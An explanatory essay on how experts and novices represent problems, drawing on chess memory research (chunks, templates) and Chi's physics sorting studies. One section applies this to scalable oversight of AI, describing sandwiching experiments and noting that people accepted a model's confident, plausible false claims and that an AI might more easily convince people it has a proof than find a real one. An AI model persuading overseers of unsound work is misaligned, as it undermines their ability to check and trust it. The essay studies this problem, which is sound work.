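# How experts and novices represent problems, and what a novice can borrow from an explanation

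## What a problem representation is, and why overseers of AI need one

A problem representation is a person's mental model of a problem, built partly from the problem statement and partly from what they already know. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1970s to explain why chess masters, physicists and doctors handle problems differently from beginners given the same facts. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, defined it as a cognitive structure that the solver constructs from their knowledge of the field and how that knowledge is organised. It includes the starting facts, goal and permitted moves from the problem statement, along with the solver's own inferences, abstractions and guess at what kind of problem it is.

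Suppose a loaf of bread rises high in its tin, sinks in the oven and comes out with a pale crust. A beginner assumes the loaf is underdone and decides that the next one needs more heat or more time. A professional baker suspects that the dough rose for too long. Dough that rises too long stretches until it can't hold its gas, and by then the yeast has eaten much of the sugar that would have browned the crust. Both people have the same facts, and neither has misread them. But the baker will ask how warm the kitchen was and how long the dough stood, while the beginner will check the thermostat and could carefully bake ten more loaves without fixing the problem.

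Chi and her co-authors describe a 1978 experiment in which Hinsley, Hayes and Simon found that college students could sort algebra word problems into types, sometimes after reading only the first phrase. A student who reads "a river steamer" may already expect a question about speeds upstream and downstream, and start looking for the speed of the current.

### Working memory and long-term memory

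Stored knowledge has this much influence because people can think about very little at once. Working memory is the ability to keep information active and do something with it. Long-term memory is everything a person has stored, whether or not they are thinking of it now. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) puts the capacity of working memory at about three or four items, though other estimates are a little higher.

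What counts as an item depends on long-term memory. The letters I, B, M, C, I, A are six items, already too many, to someone who has never seen them together, but only two to anyone who knows IBM and the CIA. Psychologists call such a familiar group a chunk. In experiments by Chen and Cowan that prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

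Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain this using the computer science concept of a pointer, which stores the address of information but not the information itself. On their account, working memory holds a few pointers to long-term memory, and each takes up one place no matter how much information it points to. However, unpacking a large chunk takes longer than retrieving a single item.

Some experts can recall more than 80 items that they have only just seen, but only when the material comes from their own field (Campitelli, 2015, *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores*). Much of the early evidence came from chess players. A larger working memory would help with any material, so the advantage must come from what the experts have stored.

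Part of that store consists of schemas. A schema is knowledge about a type of problem, including when a method applies and how to use it. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes a child who has learned to solve math word problems. The child spots the cue that points to a certain formula, then knows which numbers to look for and which to ignore, and the whole schema takes up one place in working memory. If that is right, an expert explaining a solution can write down ten steps that they hold as two chunks, while a newcomer reading the explanation has to hold all ten separately.

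### How researchers compare experts with novices

Nobody can observe a representation directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. In a recall test, people see some material for a few seconds and then reproduce it from memory. The clusters in which they recall the pieces suggest what the chunks were. In a sorting test, people group problems by how they would solve them, without solving any, and the groups show what each person regards as similar. Researchers also ask people to think aloud while they work and then analyse the transcripts, or use eye trackers to record where people look, for how long and in what order.

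"Expert" and "novice" refer to levels of experience in one field, and each study sets its own cutoff between them. Chi (2006), in *Two Approaches to the Study of Experts' Characteristics*, distinguishes an absolute approach, which studies exceptional people such as the physicist Maxwell, from a relative approach, which compares more experienced people with less experienced ones. Under the relative approach, an expert can be fairly ordinary. In the first of the 1981 physics studies, the experts were eight advanced doctoral students and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics.

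Two groups of eight are small samples, and think-aloud groups are often smaller because each transcript takes so much work. In another study in the same paper, Chi and colleagues compared two physicists with two students. They tried to trace which words in a problem had prompted each of the physicists' inferences, and warned that such reconstructions "must be speculative". The physicist William Gerace had the same worry about the whole field. In *Contributions from Cognitive Research to Mathematics and Science Education* (1992), he called the hard evidence on high-level science learning "underwhelming" and noted that many conclusions about experts and novices were deduced indirectly from how people behaved while solving problems. Researchers have since collected much more data, but the inference is still indirect.

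Eye-movement results vary a lot, even though a machine does the measuring. *Differences in visual search behavior between expert and novice individual sports athletes*, a meta-analysis, pooled seven studies with 276 people and found that experts rested their gaze longer on each spot, by 0.93 standard deviations. In six studies with 218 people, experts looked at fewer places, by 1.27 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.26, so the difference could be slight or very large. *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality*, a review, cites studies in which experts' fixations were longer than novices', shorter, or no different. Results also depend on what researchers count. In *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation*, expert clinicians reading heart traces made fewer fixations than novices within each diagnostic region but more over the whole trace,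 because they visited more of the relevant regions.

Larger samples would not fix every weakness in comparisons of experts with novices. People who have spent ten years in a field differ from beginners in age, in motivation and in having been good enough to stay. They may also differ in basic abilities. One camp, led by the psychologist Anders Ericsson, held that training accounts for nearly all of expert performance and that long practice lets people get round the ordinary limits of working memory. *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making* treats that claim as a hypothesis that needs testing. A simple comparison of experts with novices cannot test it, because the experts may have both more training and more talent.

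Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, observe that some researchers choose their experts by credentials or reputation and then study how they reason. The experts' style of reasoning can then become the standard of expertise, whether or not it produces better results. A trait can be common among experts without causing their skill, as burns on the forearms are among professional bakers. To show that a representation causes skill, researchers have to change the representation, for example by leading novices through an expert's analysis, and see whether the novices' performance changes too.

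### Overseeing work that one could not have produced

AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it could not have done themselves, and those people still have to decide whether to accept it. This is an instance of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model reliably once it matches or exceeds its supervisors. In the terms used above, the supervisor is a novice judging an expert's work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate tasks that need scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method works. And when a system seems to its overseer to be misbehaving, the problem may be the overseer's understanding.

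In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In one example, a language model has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and debunked nonsense, and people with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice. In the full design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, the experts mark the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The hope is to find methods that work the first time, when there are no experts left to ask.

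Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first small experiment along these lines in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model, in any way they liked, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU test, many of which require specialised knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer questions from the QuALITY test on a story of about 5,000 words.

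| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, depending on the prompting | 57–66% | 59–67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Leading models are now far more capable than this one, so the experiment's design is more useful than its scores. The scores also come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each and dropped one from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. The participants' confidence deserves attention. On the exam questions, it rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, going from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. When the pooled vote of all four had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

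The order of the sessions also matters, because each participant answered 100 questions with the model, seeing the correct answer after each one, before answering a different 100 alone. After that practice, they scored 57% on the exam questions without help. This is weak evidence about learning in general, since the participants weren't tested beforehand and the questions ranged so widely that little could carry over from one to the next. But it is a clear example of borrowing an ability, which means performing better while help is present, as opposed to acquiring it, which means keeping the improvement once the help is gone. An overseer who always has the aid may never need to acquire the ability, provided the aid is sound, but that condition is hard to meet when the aid is the system being inspected.

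### Solving a problem and judging a solution

Sandwiching depends on having specialists who know better than the model. For some results in 2026, very few people qualified. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, but the exponent falls back towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

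A schoolchild can understand the unit distance problem, but the answer uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Most people who work on the geometry of points do not know that field in depth. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt had little experience with the unit distance problem, but OpenAI's researchers asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct.

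Litt's experience shows how different solving a problem can be from judging a proposed solution. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried to construct a counterexample and made no progress, but after reading the model's proof he said he would accept it for any journal. Gowers had given the problem some thought over the years, but he represented it as something to prove, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A solver has to get past that representation, whereas a judge can skip this step because the proposed solution already shows where to look. The judge still needs enough knowledge to test the steps. Victor Wang estimated that the simplified argument fits into a few pages for a reader who has taken a first or second semester of graduate algebraic number theory. He added that a somewhat longer argument might have been trickier to verify, since people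 would have been less willing to put in the time.

Gowers also suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample and the second to generalise the best known construction. He suspects that the full list is fairly short. An expert needs few hints because they can supply everything else, but the same hints would not help a novice.

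Judging a solution carries its own risk, because a wrong solution also directs the judge's attention. In the same paper, Melanie Matchett Wood expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to come up with a correct one. Some participants in the 2022 experiment found ways to guard against this. On the exam questions, they asked the assistant for separate facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking. On the reading task, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it. On the exam questions, which had no story to search, Bowman and colleagues saw people accept confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

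## Chunks and templates in chess memory

Nobody could say how much knowledge the exam-takers in the 2022 experiment lacked. Chess is one of the few fields where psychologists have tried to estimate how much an expert knows. Tournament ratings rank players finely, and experimenters can set up, alter or scramble positions.

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, published the founding study in 1946. He found that masters considered better moves than weaker players, but did not consider more of them or look much further ahead. He also showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to set it up again from memory. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, while the weakest player managed about 50%. Even the weakest player was experienced, ranking at about class A,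 two steps below master in the American system.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with one master, one class A player and one beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 in the right place, the class A player 8 and the beginner 4. Chase and Simon then rearranged the pieces from real positions at random. The master's lead disappeared, so it did not come from a better general memory. All three players did worse with the random positions than the beginner had done with real ones.

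The master was not just remembering old games, because he did almost as well on positions he didn't recognise. In a further set of nine positions, he recognised four and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those, compared with 79% in the other five.

### Finding the edges of a chunk

De Groot thought masters perceived a position as large complexes of pieces, but he had no objective way to tell where one complex ended and the next began. Chase and Simon found a way to do this by timing the players' hand movements.

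Chase and Simon began with a copying task, in which the player could look at the original position on a second board as often as necessary. They assumed that a player picked up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed without looking back usually followed each other within two seconds, but when the player did look back, the gap averaged about three seconds. The memory task had no glances to film, so they treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks.

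This rule could have been arbitrary, so they checked it against the relations between the pieces. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they matched in colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession shared several of these relations far more often than chance, while pieces separated by a long pause shared them at close to the chance rate. The mix of relations within a glance in one task correlated at 0.89 with the mix within short pauses in the other.

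Of the 77 chunks the master recalled, 60 were ordinary: pawn chains (pawns that protect each other along a diagonal), kings sheltered in the corner behind their pawns, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

### From a pattern to a move

In chess notation, letters name the columns of the board and numbers name the rows. Players very often see White with a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. This arrangement is common after White castles on the king's side, a move that shelters the king near the corner.

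According to chunking theory, a strong player's eye lands near the king and the pattern passes through a branching series of tests, rather like a game of twenty questions. Is there a king on g1? Is there a pawn on f2? Each test takes about a hundredth of a second, and the player is not aware of any of them. If the answers lead to a pattern already in long-term memory, the player has recognised a chunk, and a pointer to it takes up one place in working memory. (These researchers say "short-term memory".)

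The chunk also serves as the "if" half of an if–then rule, which psychologists call a production. Many of these rules involve pawn patterns. If an enemy pawn has no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring column, for instance, a knight often belongs on the square in front of it. Recognising the pattern brings the move to mind as a candidate. The player then makes the move on an imagined board, which Chase and Simon called the mind's eye. Familiar patterns in the new position suggest the next moves in the same way, and this is how the player looks ahead.

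If working memory has five places and each holds a single piece, a player can remember 5 pieces out of 25. If each place holds a group of four or five pieces, the player can remember 20 to 25. Chase and Simon used this reasoning to explain how a master with an ordinary memory could reproduce almost a whole board.

Chase and Simon's data only partly fitted the theory. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner, as the theory predicted. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3, although everyone was supposed to have the same number of places. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or that he might be filling gaps from general knowledge. The second possibility is serious in any recall test, because De Groot had pointed out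 that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right by setting out a typical master position.

### How many patterns a master knows

The usual estimate of 50,000 patterns in a master's memory comes from MAPP, a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973 to simulate the recall test. MAPP stored patterns, recognised them on new boards and kept pointers to a few of them. It recalled more than a class A player and less than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results and estimated that a grandmaster would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. The figure of 50,000 falls within this range and is close to the number of words an educated adult knows.

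The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this estimate was far too high. A king behind three pawns looks much the same whether the pieces are white or black, and whether they stand on the left or the right. If one chunk covers all these cases, a master needs far fewer chunks. Holding argued that ignoring colour alone would halve the total.

In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) used mirror images to test whether players' chunks include exact squares. Flipping the board from top to bottom gave each side the other's arrangement, while flipping it from left to right moved the patterns to squares where they seldom occur. Both flips preserved every attack and defence between pieces. Twenty-five players saw each position for five seconds, and Gobet and Simon ran the same test on a program whose chunks included exact squares.

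| Pieces recalled correctly | Normal, or flipped top to bottom | Flipped left to right, or both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| 11 experts (one step below master) | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| 9 class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| Program, average over all sizes of store | 64.3% | 52.9% |

Masters' recall fell by 14 percentage points when the patterns moved sideways, so the patterns they recognise depend on which squares the pieces occupy as well as the relations between pieces. Pertti Saariluoma had found the same with a different method. When he assembled boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its place, players recalled them about as well as real positions. When he swapped quarters within a board, players recalled the moved parts worse than random ones, though the players may have ignored those parts because they looked odd.

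Gobet and Simon concluded that Holding was wrong about colour too, but their evidence for this is weaker. Flipping the board from top to bottom made no reliable difference to the players' recall. A single chunk for both colours would produce this result, but so would a separate chunk for each, because players see white and black castled kings in almost every game. Even if Holding is right to halve the total to 25,000 patterns, that is still within Simon and Gilmartin's range.

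The estimated number of chunks depends much more on the program. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, by Gobet and Waters, reports that a later program called CHREST matched the recall of weak club players with about 1,000 chunks, stronger club players with 3,000, a group of masters and experts with 15,000, and grandmasters with 300,000. In the earlier simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each tenfold increase in chunks added about the same number of percentage points to recall. Small gains at the top therefore require huge numbers of additional chunks, and a small change in the program can move the estimate by tens of thousands.

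### Templates

Under Chase and Simon's theory, players hold a position in working memory for a few seconds, so a distraction should wipe it out. But in 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before recalling a position and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced recall only slightly.

Players can also remember several boards at once. Gobet's review puts the limit at around four or five boards, shown one after another, with about 60% of the pieces correct. For five boards of 25 pieces, that is 75 pieces, while the original theory allowed at most 35, with seven places in working memory and chunks of four or five pieces.

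Gobet and Simon proposed the template, a large chunk that develops from positions a player has met many times. It has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces that are nearly always on the same squares in a given opening, and slots for whatever varies. Forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second in the CHREST model, so a player who recognises the opening can record the details of a new position while looking at it. Because the template itself is in long-term memory, a distraction does not erase it. Templates also include links to plans, likely moves and other templates. In this theory, visual working memory has three places instead of seven.

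A player with three places in memory can recall 19 pieces if one place holds a template of 15 pieces and the other two hold a pair each. A beginner who fills the same three places with single pieces recalls only three.

In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson set out to test both numbers and remove a flaw in the 1973 study. A hand can hold only four or five chess pieces, so players have to pause to pick up more, and the pause looks like the end of a chunk. They had four masters, four class B players and four novices (who knew the rules but had no rating) do the task both on a real board and on a computer, where everyone placed one piece at a time with a mouse.

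Players recalled as many pieces correctly on the computer as on the real board. Masters recalled 70%, class B players 45% and novices 17%. The apparent chunks, however, differed greatly. The masters' largest chunk averaged 7.5 pieces on the real board and 14.8 on the computer, where the largest averaged 9.0 for class B players and 6.3 for novices. Every group averaged fewer than three chunks on the computer, as template theory predicted, but the strongest players averaged 4.8 on real boards.

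The players do not seem to have built these large groups on the spot. In the copying task, some looked at the position for less than three seconds before placing pieces, which is too short to form a new chunk. Even then, 67% of the masters' chunks contained at least four pieces, compared with 41% for class B players and 12% for novices.

The evidence for large chunks is good, but the limit of three is less secure because the groups were tiny and the count left out pieces that players placed singly. In the mirror-image experiment, which also used a computer, masters averaged 3.8 chunks and experts 4.1. Three or four chunks is a fairer summary, and it agrees with recent estimates of working memory capacity for other material.

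### What masters keep on a random board

Chase and Simon found that their one master remembered randomly placed pieces no better than weaker players did, and many accounts of this research state this as true of masters in general. The result was slightly awkward for Chase and Simon's own theory. If 25 pieces are scattered over a board, a few will form familiar patterns by chance, and the player who knows the most patterns should notice the most of them.

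Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 45 studies of memory for random material in chess and other fields. Experts did better in 49 of the 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, level of expertise correlated with recall at r = .41. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to .29, which means that expertise accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall. The count of 49 out of 55 probably overstates the experts' advantage too, since it would leave out unpublished failures.

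For games alone, the uncorrected correlation was .42. The correlation was highest for musicians, at .69, but some of their tests used only five notes on nine possible positions, which allows far fewer random arrangements than a chess board.

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang explained the experts' small lead differently. They argued that experts remember material well when it obeys constraints that matter to the goal, such as the rules of movement or a plan of attack, and when they pay attention to those constraints. They pointed out that an ordinary random board puts pieces on random squares but takes those pieces from a real game, so each side has one king and rarely more than two knights. A master could exploit this, so Vicente and Wang predicted that the advantage would vanish if the pieces were also chosen at random.

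Gobet and Waters ran that experiment with 36 players. One of their boards had three black knights and broke the rule of one king per side.

| Pieces recalled correctly | Real positions | Random squares | Random squares and pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grandmasters | 84% | 18% | 15% |
| 12 masters and experts | 61% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 class A and B players | 55% | 14% | 14% |
| 7 class C and D players | 40% | 12% | 12% |

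Skill still correlated with recall on the fully random boards (r = .34). Players rated 100 points higher on the British scale, roughly the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster, recalled about 1.25 more pieces on average. The stronger players did no better on a general test of visual memory. They also misplaced about as many pieces as weaker players did, so wild guessing did not explain their advantage.

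This counts against Vicente and Wang's prediction, though a difference of one piece is small. Their broader point still holds, because experts' advantage shrinks as a board loses the regularities of real chess. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, reply that de Groot made much the same point in 1946, and that Vicente and Wang do not explain how players learn or retrieve anything. Gobet helped create template theory and is an author of most of the tests reported here, so independent replications would be valuable.

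### Does recognising patterns explain good chess?

Players win games by choosing moves, and remembering a board at most helps them do that. Holding therefore centred his theory on search. He argued that masters win because they look ahead more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. He thought their knowledge was mostly general and that they stored much of it in words.

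Dennis Holding's best evidence came from a 1982 experiment with Robert Reynolds, in which players from novice to expert saw random positions for a few seconds. The stronger players remembered no more of the positions than the weaker ones, but they were better at finding the best move. This result is hard to explain if skill is a matter of recognising patterns.

Gobet and Simon (1998) replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that players recognize patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. After a few imagined moves, the pieces may start to form familiar patterns, which guide the rest of the search. This reply is reasonable, and Chase and Simon had already described the process in 1973. But it also means that testing memory for the position on the board cannot measure how much recognition contributes to the choice of a move.

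Gobet and Simon accepted two of Holding's other criticisms, that the original chunks were too small and that the original theory made long-term storage too slow. They designed templates to fix both problems, but they rejected his emphasis on words. Players' recall and problem solving suffered when they had to do a visual task at the same time, though not when the extra task occupied their capacity for speech.

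A program called CHUMP chooses chess moves by pattern recognition alone, without looking ahead. It learns patterns from a database of games and links them to moves. Simon and Gobet describe its chess as weak, but masters play respectable speed chess with very little time to search. The most likely explanation is that players use recognition to choose which moves to consider and search to find out which of them work.

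Ericsson and Walter Kintsch have another theory of how practice helps experts get round the limits of working memory. They propose that experts store new information directly in long-term memory, using a retrieval structure. This is a framework they have practised so often that they can attach new items to it and find them again. In chess, the framework would be a mental board of 64 squares. The theory explains why distractions do so little harm.

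Speed is a problem for Ericsson and Kintsch's theory. In Gobet's reading, a player who had five seconds to attach 32 pieces to the framework one by one would have about 0.16 seconds for each, while the other experts Ericsson had studied needed at least a second per item. Masters have also recalled about 70% of a 26-piece board after seeing it for one second. Ericsson and Kintsch could say that players attach whole patterns to the framework, a version Gobet also considers. But then recognising patterns would explain most of the recall, and their theory would be hard to tell apart from template theory, because template slots are already a kind of retrieval structure.

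A third group of critics think that chunks leave out what a position means. Two positions can call for the same plan even when few of their pieces stand on the same squares, and a chunk tied to exact squares cannot represent what they have in common. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) describes the debate. Alexandre Linhares and Anna Freitas compared the relations between pieces within chunks and found no significant difference between strong and weak players. Linhares and Paulo Brum found that stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract similarities. Merim Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players grouped positions this way because the instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum replied that novices could not do it even when told.

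That reply is somewhat persuasive, and Gobet and Simon's theory allows for it. They noted in 1996 that a pattern can be tied to exact squares while the advice it brings to mind, such as attacking the king, is much more general. Recall tests measure the patterns, so they are a poor way to study the advice.

Gong and colleagues also tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if someone recalled them together on two successive attempts, which avoids relying on pauses. On real positions, the players' chunks differed from the non-players' in almost every respect, and higher-rated players tended to have a bigger largest chunk. So chunk size seems to track skill even when researchers do not use the two-second rule.

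### How long the store takes to build

Simon and Chase thought that building a master's store of chunks takes at least ten years of practice and study. This seems strange at first, because at their theory's rate of eight seconds per chunk, a player could learn 50,000 chunks in 111 hours and 300,000 in 667.

Most of the time must go into something else. A player has to come across the patterns and link them to moves and plans, and learning templates probably takes the longest. Gobet and Simon guess that each template takes hours to learn and that a master has several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours, or about an hour and forty minutes a day for ten years. Both inputs are guesses, so this only shows that ten years is plausible.

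Researchers also disagree about whether enough practice would make anyone a master. Ericsson and his supporters emphasise deliberate practice, effortful training aimed at improving particular parts of one's performance. In a 2007 survey of 104 Argentine players, Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that one player had needed eight times as much practice as another to reach master level. In 2014 David Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed several chess studies and estimated that deliberate practice explained about a third of the differences in skill. These figures rely on players' memories of how much they practised, and errors in those memories would make practice look less important than it is. But an eightfold gap is hard to explain by bad memory alone. Practice seems to be necessary, and some people need much more of it than others. Nobody has established why, though Gobet and Waters's visual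 memory test gave no sign that strong players start with a better memory for shapes.

### What a beginner gets from the name of a pattern

A master can tell a beginner in one sentence that Black has an isolated pawn and that White should put a knight in front of it. Once the master explains that an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring column, the beginner can find the pawn, confirm that the description is true and consider a move they would never have thought of. In less than a minute, the beginner has borrowed one if–then rule.

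A beginner can learn the rule from the master's sentence, but not the recognition that normally triggers it. In the next game the pawn will stand somewhere else among different pieces, and the beginner will have to remember to look for it, while the master will notice it without trying. The sentence also leaves out the many positions the master has seen in which the knight move fails, perhaps because Black can trade off the knight at once.

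Longer names help a beginner even less. In template theory, the name of an opening is one of several routes to a template, so it saves space in working memory only for someone who already has that template. "Giuoco Pianissimo" lets a master recall a dozen pieces on their squares, along with the usual plans for both sides. A beginner has to remember the two Italian words as well as all the pieces. This follows from the theory, but the recall experiments did not test it, since none of them gave beginners the names.

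The same gap limits what a beginner can check. They can verify that a pawn is isolated by looking at the columns on either side of it, but they can't check a master's claim that White is therefore winning, because that judgement rests on positions the beginner has never seen.

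## Surface features and underlying principles in physics problems

A physics student can read every word of a textbook problem and still miss the principle needed to solve it, because the text rarely names it. Many exercises in introductory mechanics depend on one of three principles. Newton's second law relates the total force on an object to its mass and acceleration (F = ma). Conservation of energy lets a solver equate the energy at two moments, after allowing for any lost to friction. Conservation of momentum does the same for momentum, which is mass times velocity, as long as nothing outside the system pushes on it.

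In 1981, Chi and colleagues reported four studies of whether people represent physics problems by their underlying principles. They used "surface structure" to mean the objects, physics terms and arrangements that a problem mentions, such as a spring, friction or a block on a ramp. They used "deep structure" to mean the physical law that applies to the problem.

### Sorting 24 problems

In the first study, eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates each received 24 problems on cards, three from each of eight chapters of a standard textbook. They sorted the cards by solution method, without pencil and paper, then sorted them again and explained their groups.

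Experts sorted the problems into 8.4 groups on average, and novices into 8.6. Both repeated their first sort almost exactly, so neither was grouping at random. They differed in which problems they put together. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired one of those problems with a problem about a spring pushing a block across a table, because both involve conservation of energy.

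The novices did more than match words. All eight paired a merry-go-round problem with a rotating disk problem, which required recognising the two as the same kind of object. But the novices and experts shared only five of the 20 distinct labels they used. The experts' four main labels, which included Newton's second law, energy and momentum, covered 61% of their problems, while the novices' four main labels, which included springs and inclined planes, covered 43%.

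The experts were also slower on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds per problem while the novices took 30. On the second sort, both groups needed only about 12 seconds. The experts' slowness on the first sort seems odd after the chess experiments, in which masters took in a whole board in five seconds.

One explanation, proposed by John McDermott and Jill Larkin, is that a solver's representation passes through four stages: the literal text, a picture of the objects, a description in terms of forces and energies, and finally a set of equations. Novices could have sorted the problems using the picture, while experts went on to the forces and energies, which takes longer. Chi and her co-authors preferred another account, in which a solver guesses the type of problem early and uses their knowledge of that type to complete the representation. In their fourth study, one physicist named a possible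 principle after reading, on average, only 20% of a problem. The two accounts are compatible if physicists guess early and then spend time checking the guess.

### Crossing objects with principles

In an ordinary textbook, certain objects tend to appear with certain principles, so it can be hard to tell which of the two a person is sorting by. For the second study, Chi and colleagues put together 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different principles. One pair of problems describes, in identical words, a man lowering himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one problem, which requires analyzing forces, and how fast the man hits the ground in the other, which is easiest to find using energy.

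A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems almost entirely by the objects in them. He labelled one group "Always a block of some mass hanging down", and it contained two force problems and two energy problems. He labelled another "Conservation of Energy", but the main principle in both of its problems was conservation of momentum. Chi and colleagues had included these two problems to mislead students, because their stories mentioned energy. A beginner can therefore treat the name of a principle as a surface feature.

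A fourth-year physics major mixed the two approaches, with groups such as force problems that involve springs. A graduate student sorted by principle but disagreed with the answer key on four problems, and a professor disagreed on one. These results suggest a steady progression only weakly, because the paper shows one person at each level and the professor had already spent a long time on the same problems for another task. A senior in electrical engineering made the key. When two principles could solve a problem, he listed it under the one that gave the simplest or most elegant solution.

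### What "inclined plane" brings to mind

In the third study, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about each of 20 problem types. Both groups knew a lot about inclined planes. One novice talked about the angle of the plane, the mass and height of the block, and the two coefficients of friction, which measure how strongly the surface resists a block at rest and a sliding block. He mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each would apply. She then described much the same physical details as the novice.

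Chi and colleagues turned these statements into if–then rules.

| Speaker | If... | Then... |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | the plane is smooth | use conservation of energy |
| Expert | the plane is not smooth | use the work done by friction |
| Expert | the object is in equilibrium | set the sum of the forces to zero |
| Expert | the object accelerates | use F = ma |
| Novice | a block rests on the plane | find its mass and check for friction |
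| Novice | the plane has friction | find the coefficients of friction |
| Novice | the block is at rest | (no action given) |

The experts' rules give a method and a condition for using it. Most of the novices' rules give another quantity to find, and some give no next step. The first novice put conservation of energy in the "if" half of a rule: if a problem involves conservation of energy and the heights are known, he could work out the energies. He could perhaps have applied the principle if told to, but he gave no rule for recognising when to use it.

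Chi and colleagues went slightly too far in concluding that none of the novices' rules contained an explicit method of solution. The other novice said that one can find a coefficient of friction by slowly tilting the plane until the block starts to move, which is a good method. He also knew that a ball rolling down one frictionless slope will climb to the same height on a slope facing it. This follows from conservation of energy, but he gave it as a fact about slopes. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a related report, concludes more carefully that novices' weaknesses include not knowing when to use their knowledge of physics and, among the less successful ones, gaps in that knowledge.

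### A block dropped onto a spring

In the fourth study, two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students who had earned an A in it read the same 20 crossed problems. They thought aloud about the "basic approach" they would take to each. The physicists named principles and seemed to disagree on only three problems, mainly because one treated problems with friction as a separate type. The students couldn't name an approach. They either described problem solving in general terms, such as working out what was happening and then looking for formulas, or started on the equations.

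In one problem, a block of mass M falls from a height h onto a spring of stiffness k, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. One of the physicists paused after reading that the block was dropped from a height. According to Chi and colleagues, this phrase made her think of conservation of energy, and she then checked whether the rest of the problem fitted. She needed a clear starting state, a clear final state and no loss of energy in between. The point of maximum compression gave her the final state, because the block is motionless there for an instant.

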